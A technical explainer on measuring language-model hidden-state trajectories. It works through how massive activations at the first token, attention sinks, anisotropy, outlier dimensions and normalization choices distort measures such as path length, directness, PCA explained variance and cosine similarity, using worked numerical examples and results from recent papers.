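# Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and projection artifacts in the analysis of language-model hidden-state trajectories

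## What is a hidden-state trajectory, and what is measured on it?

A hidden-state trajectory is the sequence of vectors that a language model computes at one layer for the successive tokens of a text. Each vector is a list of several thousand numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the successive points form a path. Researchers measure the length, straightness and spread of these paths to learn more about how a model works through a problem than its written answer shows. These measurements can be misleading because unrelated hidden states tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), individual coordinates can have extreme values (outlier dimensions), and two-dimensional plots can show shapes that are not present in the original vectors (projection artifacts).

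### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. These vectors have 4,096 coordinates in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 8,192 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks, with 32 in the smaller model and 80 in the larger.

A layer has two working parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

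$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token after one complete layer is that token's hidden state at that layer.

Before each part does its work, the model normalizes the input. Most modern models normalize a copy and leave the residual stream itself alone, an arrangement that Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, call the pre-norm design. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector $x$ of $d$ coordinates by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_i$:

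$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Normalizing $x$ gives the same result if $x$ becomes ten times longer, so a hidden state can grow very long without the next layer receiving a larger input. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) uses this scale invariance in its derivations. Length still matters because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. After the last layer, the model applies one more normalization, the final norm, and multiplies the result by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores become the probabilities of the next token.

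### How a trajectory is recorded

Anderson (2026) used a typical protocol in *The Geometry of Thought*. He gave the two Llama models above school mathematics problems, legal classification tasks, science questions and programming exercises, and collected more than 25,000 texts of step-by-step reasoning. The models generated greedily, always choosing the most probable next token, and stopped after at most 512 tokens. If a text was still in progress at that limit, both the text and its trajectory end mid-argument.

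Anderson then ran the model a second time, over the prompt and the generated text together, and kept the final-layer state of every token. A prompt of $P$ tokens and a generated text of $T$ tokens give a table of $P+T$ rows. The trajectory starts with the state of the last prompt token, $h_0$, because the model predicts the first generated token from it, and continues with the states of the generated tokens, $h_1, \dots, h_T$. For example, a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 200 give 300 rows, and the last 201 form the trajectory.

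Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change its state. A second pass over the generated text should therefore reproduce the states computed during generation, apart from rounding. Some researchers skip the second pass and record states during generation. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) does this for texts of up to 15,000 tokens, recording one state per step at the last position. When generation stops, the last token has no state yet, because a model computes a token's state only when it processes that token to predict the next one. *STONIC* (2026) therefore has the model take one extra step and discards the extra token.

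It is also easy to misalign states and tokens by one position, because the model chooses each token from the hidden state of the previous one. In a reply to the forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a commenter reported a small, informal check on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The state from which the model chose a token had only moderate cosine similarity to that token's own state in a later pass, which is unsurprising for states of neighbouring tokens.

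Some trajectories have fewer than one point per token. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, kept every tenth generated token. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses one state per sentence, and *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses one per turn of a conversation. A layer trajectory instead follows a single token or word through the layers, as in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026). The formulas below work for trajectories through the text and through the layers, but the results have different meanings.

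### Measures of a path

Four points in three dimensions are enough to show how the measures work:

$$h_0=(1,2,2),\quad h_1=(3,4,3),\quad h_2=(4,2,5),\quad h_3=(2,1,3)$$

The norm of a state is its distance from the origin, $\|h\| = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$. The four norms are 3, 5.83, 6.71 and 3.74.

A step is the difference between successive states, $s_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and its norm is the Euclidean distance between them. Here the steps are $(2,2,1)$, $(1,-2,2)$ and $(-2,-1,-2)$, and each has norm 3.

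Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The dot product of $h_0$ and $h_1$ is $3+8+6=17$, so their cosine similarity is $17/(3 \times 5.83)$, or about 0.97. For $h_2$ and $h_3$ it is 0.996.

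Path length adds up the steps, and directness divides the distance between the two ends by that sum:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|s_t\|, \qquad D = \frac{\|h_T-h_0\|}{L}$$

In the example, $L = 9$. The endpoints differ by $(1,-1,1)$, which has length 1.73, so the directness is $D = 1.73/9 = 0.19$. Directness ranges from 0 for a path that returns to its start to 1 for a straight path. Some work uses the inverse, the length-to-chord ratio, which is 5.2 here.

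The turning angle is the angle between one step and the next:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\left(\frac{s_t\cdot s_{t+1}}{\|s_t\|\,\|s_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

The dot product of the first two steps is $2-4+2=0$, so the path turns 90 degrees between them. The dot product of the second and third is $-2+2-4=-4$, which gives a cosine of $-4/9$ and a turn of about 116 degrees. A turn of 0 degrees means that the path continues straight, and a turn of 180 degrees means that it reverses direction.

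Papers often report the turn under other names. Anderson averages the cosines of successive steps and calls the result coherence. It is −0.22 in the example, and he found about −0.4 in all four subject areas and both model sizes. *Geometry of Divergence* calls the same cosine "temporal curvature", so a high value there means a straight path. Gjølbye and colleagues use Menger curvature, which is the inverse of the radius of the circle through three successive points. In the example, it is 0.47 and 0.57 for the two triples. Unlike the turning angle, Menger curvature depends on scale, so doubling every coordinate halves it.

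Adding one fixed vector to all four points in the example changes the norms and the cosines between states. It doesn't change the steps, so the path length, directness and turning angles stay the same. Leaving out points changes these three measures. Without $h_1$, the path length falls from 9 to 7.24 and the directness rises from 0.19 to 0.24, although the endpoints are the same. Values from a study that keeps every tenth token are therefore not comparable with values from one that keeps every token.

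### Which layer, and before or after the final norm

Hidden states differ greatly in scale across layers. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, Ning and colleagues found that the mean norm rises gradually from layer to layer, jumps in the last block and drops again after the final norm. They scaled every state to unit length before plotting several layers together, because the large norms of the late layers would otherwise have hidden all other variation. Two paths of the same shape, one in an early layer and one in a late layer, would also differ in length. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) omits the first quarter of the layers and the final layer from its plots, because the first few and the final layers add so much more to the residual stream than the middle ones that smaller differences would not be visible.

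Rescaling cannot remove all dependence on the layer. Gjølbye and colleagues measured directness at five evenly spaced layers and correlated it with problem difficulty, after correcting for text length. For reasoning-trained models on competitive programming problems, the correlation was positive at all five layers, between +0.26 and +0.48. On logic puzzles it ranged from −0.30 to +0.49 depending on the layer. They report the median over the five layers, which guards against picking a convenient layer, but the median for the logic puzzles (+0.27) does not show that the sign changes. Other researchers fix one layer in advance, usually near the middle or at about two-thirds of the depth. Anderson uses the last layer, from which the model computes its next-token scores, so his trajectories track successive predictions more closely than middle-layer trajectories would.

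The last layer's hidden states can be recorded before or after the model's final normalization, and papers often leave this choice unstated. According to *Model outputs*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used transformers library, a model can return one set of hidden states for the embeddings and one for each layer, and some models normalize the last set before returning it. The appendix to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, from a check of the library's source code for Llama and Qwen2 models, that every set between the embeddings and the last layer is the raw residual stream, while the last set is taken after the final norm. For these models, a comparison of all the layers through this interface therefore mixes raw states with normalized ones from the last layer. Anderson's methods section does not specify the recording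 point, but he ran Llama models through this library and took the output of the model's main body, so his states were probably normalized.

The four-point example shows how much this can matter. The right-hand column gives the same measures after RMSNorm, with all gains set to 1.

| Measure | Raw states | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | 3, 5.83, 6.71, 3.74 | 1.73 for all four |
| Step lengths | 3, 3, 3 | 0.41, 0.79, 0.15 |
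| Path length | 9 | 1.36 |
| Directness | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Turning angles | 90°, 116° | 105°, 61° |

Normalization puts all four points on a sphere around the origin. The last step, from $h_2$ to $h_3$, changed mostly the length of the state and hardly its direction, so it nearly disappears, and a path that looked indirect becomes fairly direct. Both columns are valid, since the layers add to the raw states and the model turns the normalized ones into predictions. But readers cannot interpret the directness a paper reports unless they know which states it used.

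### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which a set of states varies most, and it is the usual way to draw a trajectory on paper. Put $n$ states into the rows of a matrix, subtract the mean state from every row, and call the result $Z$. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1} Z^\top Z$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of the states' covariance matrix, unit vectors at right angles to each other, ordered by their eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the states along $w_j$, and its share of the total, $\lambda_j / \sum_k \lambda_k$, is the explained variance of that component. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows each centred state $z$ at the position $(z \cdot w_1, z \cdot w_2)$ and discards the variation along all other components, which can be most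 of the total. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, 40 components captured only about half of the variance, so a plot of the first two would omit at least the other half.

Researchers also count the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance. Anderson's $d_{95}$ is the smallest number that explains 95%, and his main result is that it fell from 501 in the 8B model to 274 in the 70B model on legal tasks. The meaning of this number depends on which states are in the matrix. Anderson computes the global $d_{95}$ over only the starting states $h_0$, one per text, so it measures how the prompts spread out before the model generates any text. A separate local version uses all the states of a single trajectory. Centring is also a choice, and Ning and colleagues left it out of their plots to keep the origin in place.

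### The assumption behind the measures

All of these measures give every coordinate and every token equal weight. The norm and the dot product sum over all coordinates, path length adds up the full length of every step, and the covariance matrix includes each state once. In a sum of squares, a coordinate a hundred times larger than its neighbour therefore contributes ten thousand times as much. Equal weighting works well if the coordinates vary on similar scales and no token lies far from the rest. Hidden states break that assumption because they contain massive activations (values in a few tokens' states that are orders of magnitude larger than the others), rogue dimensions that dominate the dot product, and an offset common to all states of a layer.

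## Why is the first token's state so large, and how does it distort a trajectory?

In most current language models, the hidden state of a text's first token is tens to thousands of times longer than later states. The extra length appears in an early layer, is concentrated in a few coordinates and lasts almost to the end of the network. These extreme values are called massive activations, and a token that has them is a spike token. A spike token is often also an attention sink, meaning it receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. One spike token among two hundred ordinary tokens can account for more than nine tenths of a trajectory's total squared size. Measures such as explained variance and directness then reflect that token more than the path.

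### How the extreme values enter and leave

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks the three largest coordinates of the hidden state through Llama and Qwen models, before and after every attention and feed-forward step. Their values rise sharply in an early layer, stay level through the middle of the network and drop back near the end.

One or two early feed-forward networks cause the rise by writing extreme values into the residual stream. Later layers typically add updates a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates, so the extreme values persist. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign, and the sum returns to the normal range. The table gives the layers for five of the models.

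| Model | Number of layers | Extreme values appear in | Extreme values disappear in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 2 | layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | layers 4 and 5 | layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | layer 5 | layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | layer 7 | layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | layer 7 | layer 40 |

In Llama 3 8B, the last layer's feed-forward network cancels the massive activations, so the state after layer 31 of 32 still contains them. They occur in the same few coordinates in every text. The weights that can produce them stand out at coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062, out of 4,096.

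### The feed-forward network as an amplifier

A feed-forward network in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input. For a normalized state $x$ it computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here the three $W$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ stays close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to 0 for large negative $z$. Sun and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B it changes its input very little when the token is a spike token. Replacing $\text{SiLU}(z)$ by $z$ makes every output coordinate $k$ a quadratic function of the input:

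$$F(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\, x$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. For most coordinates, all its eigenvalues are modest. For the spike coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest, so only the part of $x$ along its eigenvector $s$ counts:

$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2$$

If we count the learned gains as part of the weight matrices, normalization sets the length of $x$ to $\sqrt{d}$, so its squared dot product with $s$ is $d\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a state with no particular relation to $s$ has a cosine of about 1/64 with it, which makes the squared dot product about 1. A cosine of 0.5 makes it 1,024, so moderate alignment with this one direction raises the output about a thousandfold.

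All the spike coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so each one is the same number $d\cos^2\varphi$ multiplied by its own $\lambda_k$. They therefore become large together and in fixed proportions. Two spike tokens receive almost the same added vector up to a scale factor, even if the tokens are unrelated.

The first token aligns with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which are linear functions of the tokens' normalized states. The first token's weight on itself is 1 in every head, so attention applies the same linear map to its normalized state in every text. In a trained model this map turns the state towards $s$. Sun and colleagues tested this by putting each vocabulary item in the first position. Depending on the model, 98.4% to 99.9% of the items became spike tokens there, and they rarely did so in later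 positions. Most of the items that did not become spike tokens in the first position were characters from rarely used scripts, whose embeddings had probably received too few training updates to move far from their starting values.

### How a large state becomes an attention sink

The next layer reads the state after normalization, which scales down the huge values and leaves all the others close to zero. For example, a state with 4,096 coordinates and a norm of 20 spread evenly has about 0.31 in each coordinate, which RMSNorm scales to 1. If one of those coordinates is 1,000 instead, RMSNorm scales it to about 64 and the others to about 0.02. The values that distinguish this token from other tokens are then fifty times smaller than they would be without the spike. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues compared the states of spike tokens before and after the layer in which the spike appears. The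 states pointed in varying directions before that layer and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much attention the first gives the second. A spike token's vector is nearly constant and its key depends on only a few coordinates, so the key is almost the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually span only one or two dimensions. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so those heads give most of their attention to the spike token.

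Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that heavy attention to the first token helps the model. Attention averages information over tokens, and many rounds of averaging would make all the states alike. The first token's value vector is short, so a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which limits the averaging. About 80% of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong attention sinks. When the researchers changed one word in a text (for example, "greatest" to "best"), the change spread much further through the states of Gemma 7B if they had removed the start-of-text token, the special token that many models place before every text. Removing the start token before running a model therefore changes the whole trajectory, while deleting its row from the recorded states changes only the analysis.

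Spikes and sinks usually occur together, but a model can have one without the other. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7B model from scratch that differed in a single design choice. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of the text received more than 30% of its attention on average. The standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and sinks in 46% of heads. Adding a normalization at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Adding a learned gate on each channel of the attention output, which lets the model switch heads off directly, cut the largest activation to 202 and the share of heads with sinks to 4.5%. Computing the loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 raised the largest activation to 38,470 and cut the share of heads with sinks to 13%. All these models predicted text about equally well. Attention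 maps are therefore a poor guide to whether a model has massive activations, and researchers need to check the norms of its states.

### Other accounts from 2026

Several groups have proposed different explanations of the spike.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer per model, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, normalization gives the first token and the other tokens inputs of similar size. At layer 7, the first token's state is concentrated on the coordinates with the largest learned gains, so it has a much larger norm after normalization, and the feed-forward network enlarges it again. Their ablations suggest that the feed-forward network produces the massive activation and the gains regulate its size. Sun and colleagues fold the same gains into the weight matrices, so both groups may well be describing the same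 multiplication in different terms.

The other evidence fits less well with the claim that a single layer is responsible. Sun and colleagues found that two layers inject extreme values in Qwen2.5 7B. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the massive activations completely required intervening in two layers of the related Qwen2 7B and three layers of Pythia 410M.

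In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that SiLU leaves the inputs of spike tokens nearly unchanged. They compared the vectors before and after SiLU in six models. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity and the ratio of norms would both be close to 1. In Llama 2 7B they were 0.97 and 0.81, roughly in line with the assumption, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B they were 0.23 and 0.16, and in QwQ-32B they were 0.30 and 0.12.

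The amplification is quadratic even without the assumption. Suppose one input coordinate, with value $v$, is much larger than the rest. Each hidden unit of the feed-forward network receives roughly $v$ times a weight. SiLU leaves large positive products almost unchanged and sets negative ones to nearly zero. The remaining units still multiply two quantities roughly proportional to $v$, so the output is roughly $v^2$ times a fixed vector.

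Mao and colleagues found such a coordinate in all six models and call it the gating channel. In Llama 3.2 1B it is channel 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel and values below 2 in magnitude in all others. The other tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Mao and colleagues also fed the network random vectors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Massive activations appeared in the output when the largest value was in channel 894, but not when it was in channel 0 or channel 1742. The spike arises in layer 2 in four of the six models, in layer 3 in Ministral-3 3B and in layer 5 of 64 in QwQ-32B.

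One of their experiments suggests that channel 894 is not the whole explanation. They overwrote the first token's value in this channel and measured the average attention the token received in the next layer. It received 89% with the original value and about the same at every setting down to −2.5, a range that includes the values of ordinary tokens. The share fell, to 46%, only below about −7.5, where the massive activations also disappeared. A large value in this channel is enough to produce a spike from a random vector. But the first token remained an attention sink when the channel held an ordinary value, so the rest of its state must contribute too.

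Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, ask how a model recognizes the first token in the first place, and their answer lies in the averaging that attention performs. Model the value vectors as unit vectors that each have cosine $a$ with a common direction and are otherwise random. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the output is

$$a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

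For the first token, the only weight is 1, so the expression equals 1. A token that spreads its attention over many others has a small $\sum_i p_i^2$ and a shorter output, because the random parts partly cancel. With $a=0.5$ and equal weights on 64 tokens, the expected squared length is 0.26. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 for the first token's attention output in the first layer and 0.59 for the token at index 64. The first layer's feed-forward network can separate the first token from the rest, and the second layer's feed-forward network enlarges the first token's state. After these two layers, that state points in nearly the same direction in all texts.

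The start-of-text token matters less in Llama models than in Mistral models. Without it, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell only from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the share did not change from the third layer on. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's training with a sliding attention window, because the first token of a long text eventually falls outside the window. Whether a recording from a Mistral model contains a first-token spike may therefore depend on whether the tokenizer added the start token.

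*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that GPT-2 has a different mechanism. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for the first position into massive activations. A learned offset in the queries then draws attention to those coordinates. In the unmodified model, the first position received on average 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text. Swapping the processed position signal between the first two positions reduced this to 3.5%, while erasing the first token's embedding left it at 56%. Other models lack the query offset or the learned position vectors and still have attention sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different mechanisms.

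Much of the disagreement between these accounts arises because they describe separate steps of the same process. Peng and colleagues explain how the model detects the first position, Mao and colleagues describe the signal that reaches the feed-forward network, and Sun and colleagues describe how that signal grows. In the Llama and Qwen models, the spike appears early, occupies a few fixed coordinates and looks almost the same in every text. These details matter most for analysing trajectories, and they are not in dispute.

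### Spikes after the first token

Periods and newlines can also become spike tokens. Sun and colleagues trace this to the embeddings of these tokens, which are nearly parallel to the gains of the early normalizations. The normalized state of such a token is unusually large, so several heads give most of their attention to the token itself. It then resembles a first token, which can attend only to itself, and the same fixed linear maps turn it towards the amplified direction. The effect should be strongest near the start of a text, where a delimiter competes with fewer earlier tokens for attention. Reasoning text contains many newlines, so a trajectory that starts after the prompt can still contain these spikes.

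Tokens in a long repetition can also resemble a first token. If a text consists of one token repeated many times, all the value vectors in the first layer are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same vector and every token gets the attention output that a first token would get. This fits a finding by another group, reported by Peng and colleagues, that the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models when the input consists only of a repeated first token, because all the hidden states are the same and none stands out. When a repetition begins in the middle of a text, its tokens should become more like a first token as the run takes up more of the attention. Models sometimes fall into such loops in long generated text, especially when they always choose the most probable token, as in Anderson's protocol. The argument does not apply to GPT-2, where repeated tokens still differ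 in their position vectors.

Blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens can also be enough to make it a sink, according to an experiment by Li and colleagues that Peng and colleagues cite. When texts of unequal length are batched, the shorter ones are often filled up with padding tokens on the left, and the padding is hidden from attention. The first real token can then attend only to itself, so it should carry the spike, although it is not in row 0 of the table. An analysis that always deletes row 0 would delete padding and keep the spike.

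### The bound on the top direction

A single long state necessarily dominates the spectrum of a trajectory, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved by how much. Put the states $x_0, x_1, \dots$ into the rows of a matrix $X$. The largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the squared size of the states along their strongest common direction, and all the squared singular values together add up to the total squared size of the states. In symbols,

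$$\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1}\|Xv\|^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_i (x_i\cdot v)^2$$

Any unit vector $v$ gives a lower bound on this maximum. The proof chooses the direction of the first state, $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$. The first state then contributes its full squared norm, $M=\|x_0\|^2$. Every other state contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its angle to the first state. If $R$ is the sum of the squared norms of the other states and $\alpha$ is the weighted average of their $\cos^2\theta_i$,

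$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The total squared size is $M+R$. Dividing by it and writing $c=M/R$ gives a bound on the top-direction share, the fraction of the total squared size that lies along the strongest direction:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R} \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call this share "anisotropy", but it differs from the average cosine similarity between unrelated states. The share approaches 1 if the first state is much longer than all the others combined, whatever their directions. It also approaches 1 if the other states line up with the first, which can happen without any spike.

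They compared the bound with measurements on Pythia 410M, averaged over 100 texts. In the layers with massive activations, $\sigma_1^2$ was almost equal to the squared norm of the first state alone and to the squared Frobenius norm of the whole matrix, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing to the spectrum. In the early layers, before the massive activations appear, the bound is too loose to predict much.

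The same authors measured how concentrated the spectrum is with the entropy $H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of the total squared size along the $j$th direction. Low entropy means that a few directions dominate. They computed it for six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems, along with the norm of the first token and the share of heads with a sink at that token. All three changed abruptly in the same layer. The change in norm from one layer to the next had a correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy (standard deviation across models 0.18), and of 0.58 with the change in the share of sinks one layer later (standard deviation 0.25). A single large jump can dominate such correlations, so they mainly show that the jumps coincide, and are weaker evidence that the quantities follow each other in the remaining layers.

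Their ablations give better evidence about causes. They removed the feed-forward network's update to the first token in the layers where its norm grows. In Llama 3 8B, removing the update in the first layer alone kept the first token's norm within twice that of the other tokens, when it is normally at least a hundred times larger. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. The first layer was enough even though the spike arises in the second, which fits the two-layer circuit of Peng and colleagues, in which the first layer marks the token and the second enlarges it. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, removing the update in one of the relevant layers only partly reduced the effect, but removing it in all of them restored the entropy.

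When the massive activations were removed from Pythia 410M, its spectrum spread out again as in the other models, but unlike in those models, its attention sinks stayed. This agrees with the results of Sun and colleagues, who trained models from scratch and found that some had sinks without massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a stage in which the model compresses its representations, and they note that simple classifiers extract information best from the middle layers. The bound does not imply that the ordinary tokens' states become compressed. If one row accounts for nearly all of the matrix's squared size, the entropy is low even when the other rows are as spread out as before. Recomputing the entropy without the first row would show whether the other tokens' states are also compressed. The ablation cannot show this, because it also changes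 how the model processes every later token.

Gemma 7B produces the imbalance differently. All its states have large norms from the start, and the model shrinks the ordinary ones in the middle layers instead of enlarging the first. The bound still applies because it depends only on the ratio $c$. The proof assumes one massive row. With several spike tokens, the strongest few directions would together take up most of the total.

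### A worked example

Suppose that a trajectory at a middle layer has 201 states. The first has norm 1,000, and the other 200 have norm 20 and are nearly at right angles to the first and to each other. The ratio of 50 is modest by the standards of the measurements above. Then $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $R = 200\times 400 = 80{,}000$, and $\alpha$ is close to zero. The top-direction share is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}080{,}000} \approx 0.93$$

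Without the first state, the 200 others spread their total equally over 200 directions, and the share is 0.005.

Centring does not help. The mean of all 201 states is only about 5 units long, because the first state has a weight of only 1/201 in it. Subtracting the mean shortens the first state from 1,000 to 995, and the share is still 0.93. A PCA plot of this trajectory would therefore show one point far out at one end of the first axis and all the others piled up at the other end, with that axis explaining 93% of the variance.

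The first state also changes the path's length and directness. The first step has length $\sqrt{1000^2+20^2}$, or about 1,000, and each of the remaining 199 steps has length $\sqrt{20^2+20^2}$, or about 28.3. The path length is 6,629, and the first step makes up 15% of it. The distance between the two ends is also about 1,000, so the directness is $1000/6629 = 0.15$. Without the first state, the ends are 28.3 apart on a path of length 5,628, and the directness is 0.005, which is thirty times lower.

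A spike in the middle of the path, for example at a newline, lowers directness instead, because it adds two steps of length 1,000, one out and one back, without moving the endpoints. The table compares the three cases.

| Measure | 200 ordinary states | Spike state first | Spike state in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-direction share | 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Principal components for 95% of the variance | 190 | 66 | 66 |
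| Path length | 5,628 | 6,629 | 7,601 |
| Directness | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Average turning angle | 120° | 120° | 120° |

The average turning angle barely changes because it weights every turn equally, regardless of step length. At a spike in the middle, the path turns by about 178 degrees, but this is only one of 199 turns. The average cosine similarity between pairs of states also changes little, since only 200 of the 20,100 pairs include the spike state.

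The distortion shrinks as the text gets longer. With the same norms, the top-direction share for $T$ ordinary states is $2500/(2500+T)$, which is 0.93 for 200 tokens, 0.5 for 2,500 and 0.2 for 10,000. If a researcher compared short and long answers at a middle layer without removing the first token, the long answers would appear to use more dimensions, even if the ordinary states behaved identically in both. Harder problems tend to produce longer answers, so this artifact could be mistaken for an effect of difficulty.

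### Which trajectories largely escape

The last layer is the safest place to record because the late blocks have cancelled the massive activations. The ordinary states also grow with depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the ratio between the first token's norm and the typical norm falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10. A ratio just under 10 can still distort the analysis. With 200 ordinary states at right angles to each other, a first state ten times as long as the others would hold a third of the total squared size. After the final norm, the states have similar lengths, and little of this distortion remains.

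In models that cancel the first token's massive activations late, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, these activations are still present at the layer just before the last. Researchers often choose layers near the middle or at two thirds of the depth for trajectory studies, and these layers lie well inside the range where the activations are at full size. A layer trajectory that follows the first token itself has two enormous steps, one where the massive activations appear and one where they vanish.

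Starting the trajectory after the prompt also removes the first token, which is the most reliable source of spikes. Anderson's trajectories have both protections, since they come from the last layer and begin with the last prompt token. Gjølbye and colleagues included middle layers but used only generated tokens, so only spikes within the generated text could affect their results. Researchers should also check the token where the trajectory starts. Prompts often end with a newline, and if that newline is a spike token at the chosen layer, the trajectory begins with the kind of outlier they meant to exclude.

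## Why do unrelated states look similar?

Two hidden states from unrelated texts often point in nearly the same direction. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.885 between the hidden states of random pairs of tokens in the last layer of GPT-2. The average would be zero for independent vectors with uniformly random directions. Researchers call this tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions anisotropy.

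Two separate causes can distort the comparison of states. A common offset is a mean vector shared by all states of a layer, and it makes every pair look similar. A coordinate with extreme variance determines almost alone which states look close or far apart. A rogue dimension is a coordinate that dominates a similarity measure through either its mean or its variance. The two causes affect different measures of a trajectory, and subtracting the mean removes only the common offset.

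### The two causes in 768 coordinates

If states had 768 coordinates, each an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a state's squared norm would be about 768, and the cosine similarity of two states would usually be within a few hundredths of 0.

Now give one coordinate a mean of 100 and leave the rest alone. The dot product of two states averages 10,000, all of it from that coordinate, so

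$$\cos \approx \frac{100^2}{100^2+768} \approx 0.93$$

The other 767 coordinates are still unrelated. Subtracting the mean state from every state removes the offset and returns the cosine to about 0.

In the second case, the coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The squared distance between two states averages $2\times(10{,}000+767)=21{,}534$, and this one coordinate accounts for 20,000 of this, or 93%. Centring has no effect because the mean is already 0. Standardization divides the coordinate by 100, which gives it the same variance as the others.

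The average cosine similarity in this second case is about 0, since the product of the two extreme values is negative as often as it is positive. Individual pairs are still far from 0. Two states that both have 67 in that coordinate have a cosine of about 0.85, and two states with 67 and −67 have a cosine of about −0.85.

| Measure | Noise only | One coordinate with mean 100 | One coordinate with standard deviation 100 |
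|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Top-direction share, without centring | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Explained variance of the first principal component | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| Typical norm | 28 | 104 | 104 |
| Typical distance between two states | 39 | 39 | 147 |

The values assume many more states than coordinates.

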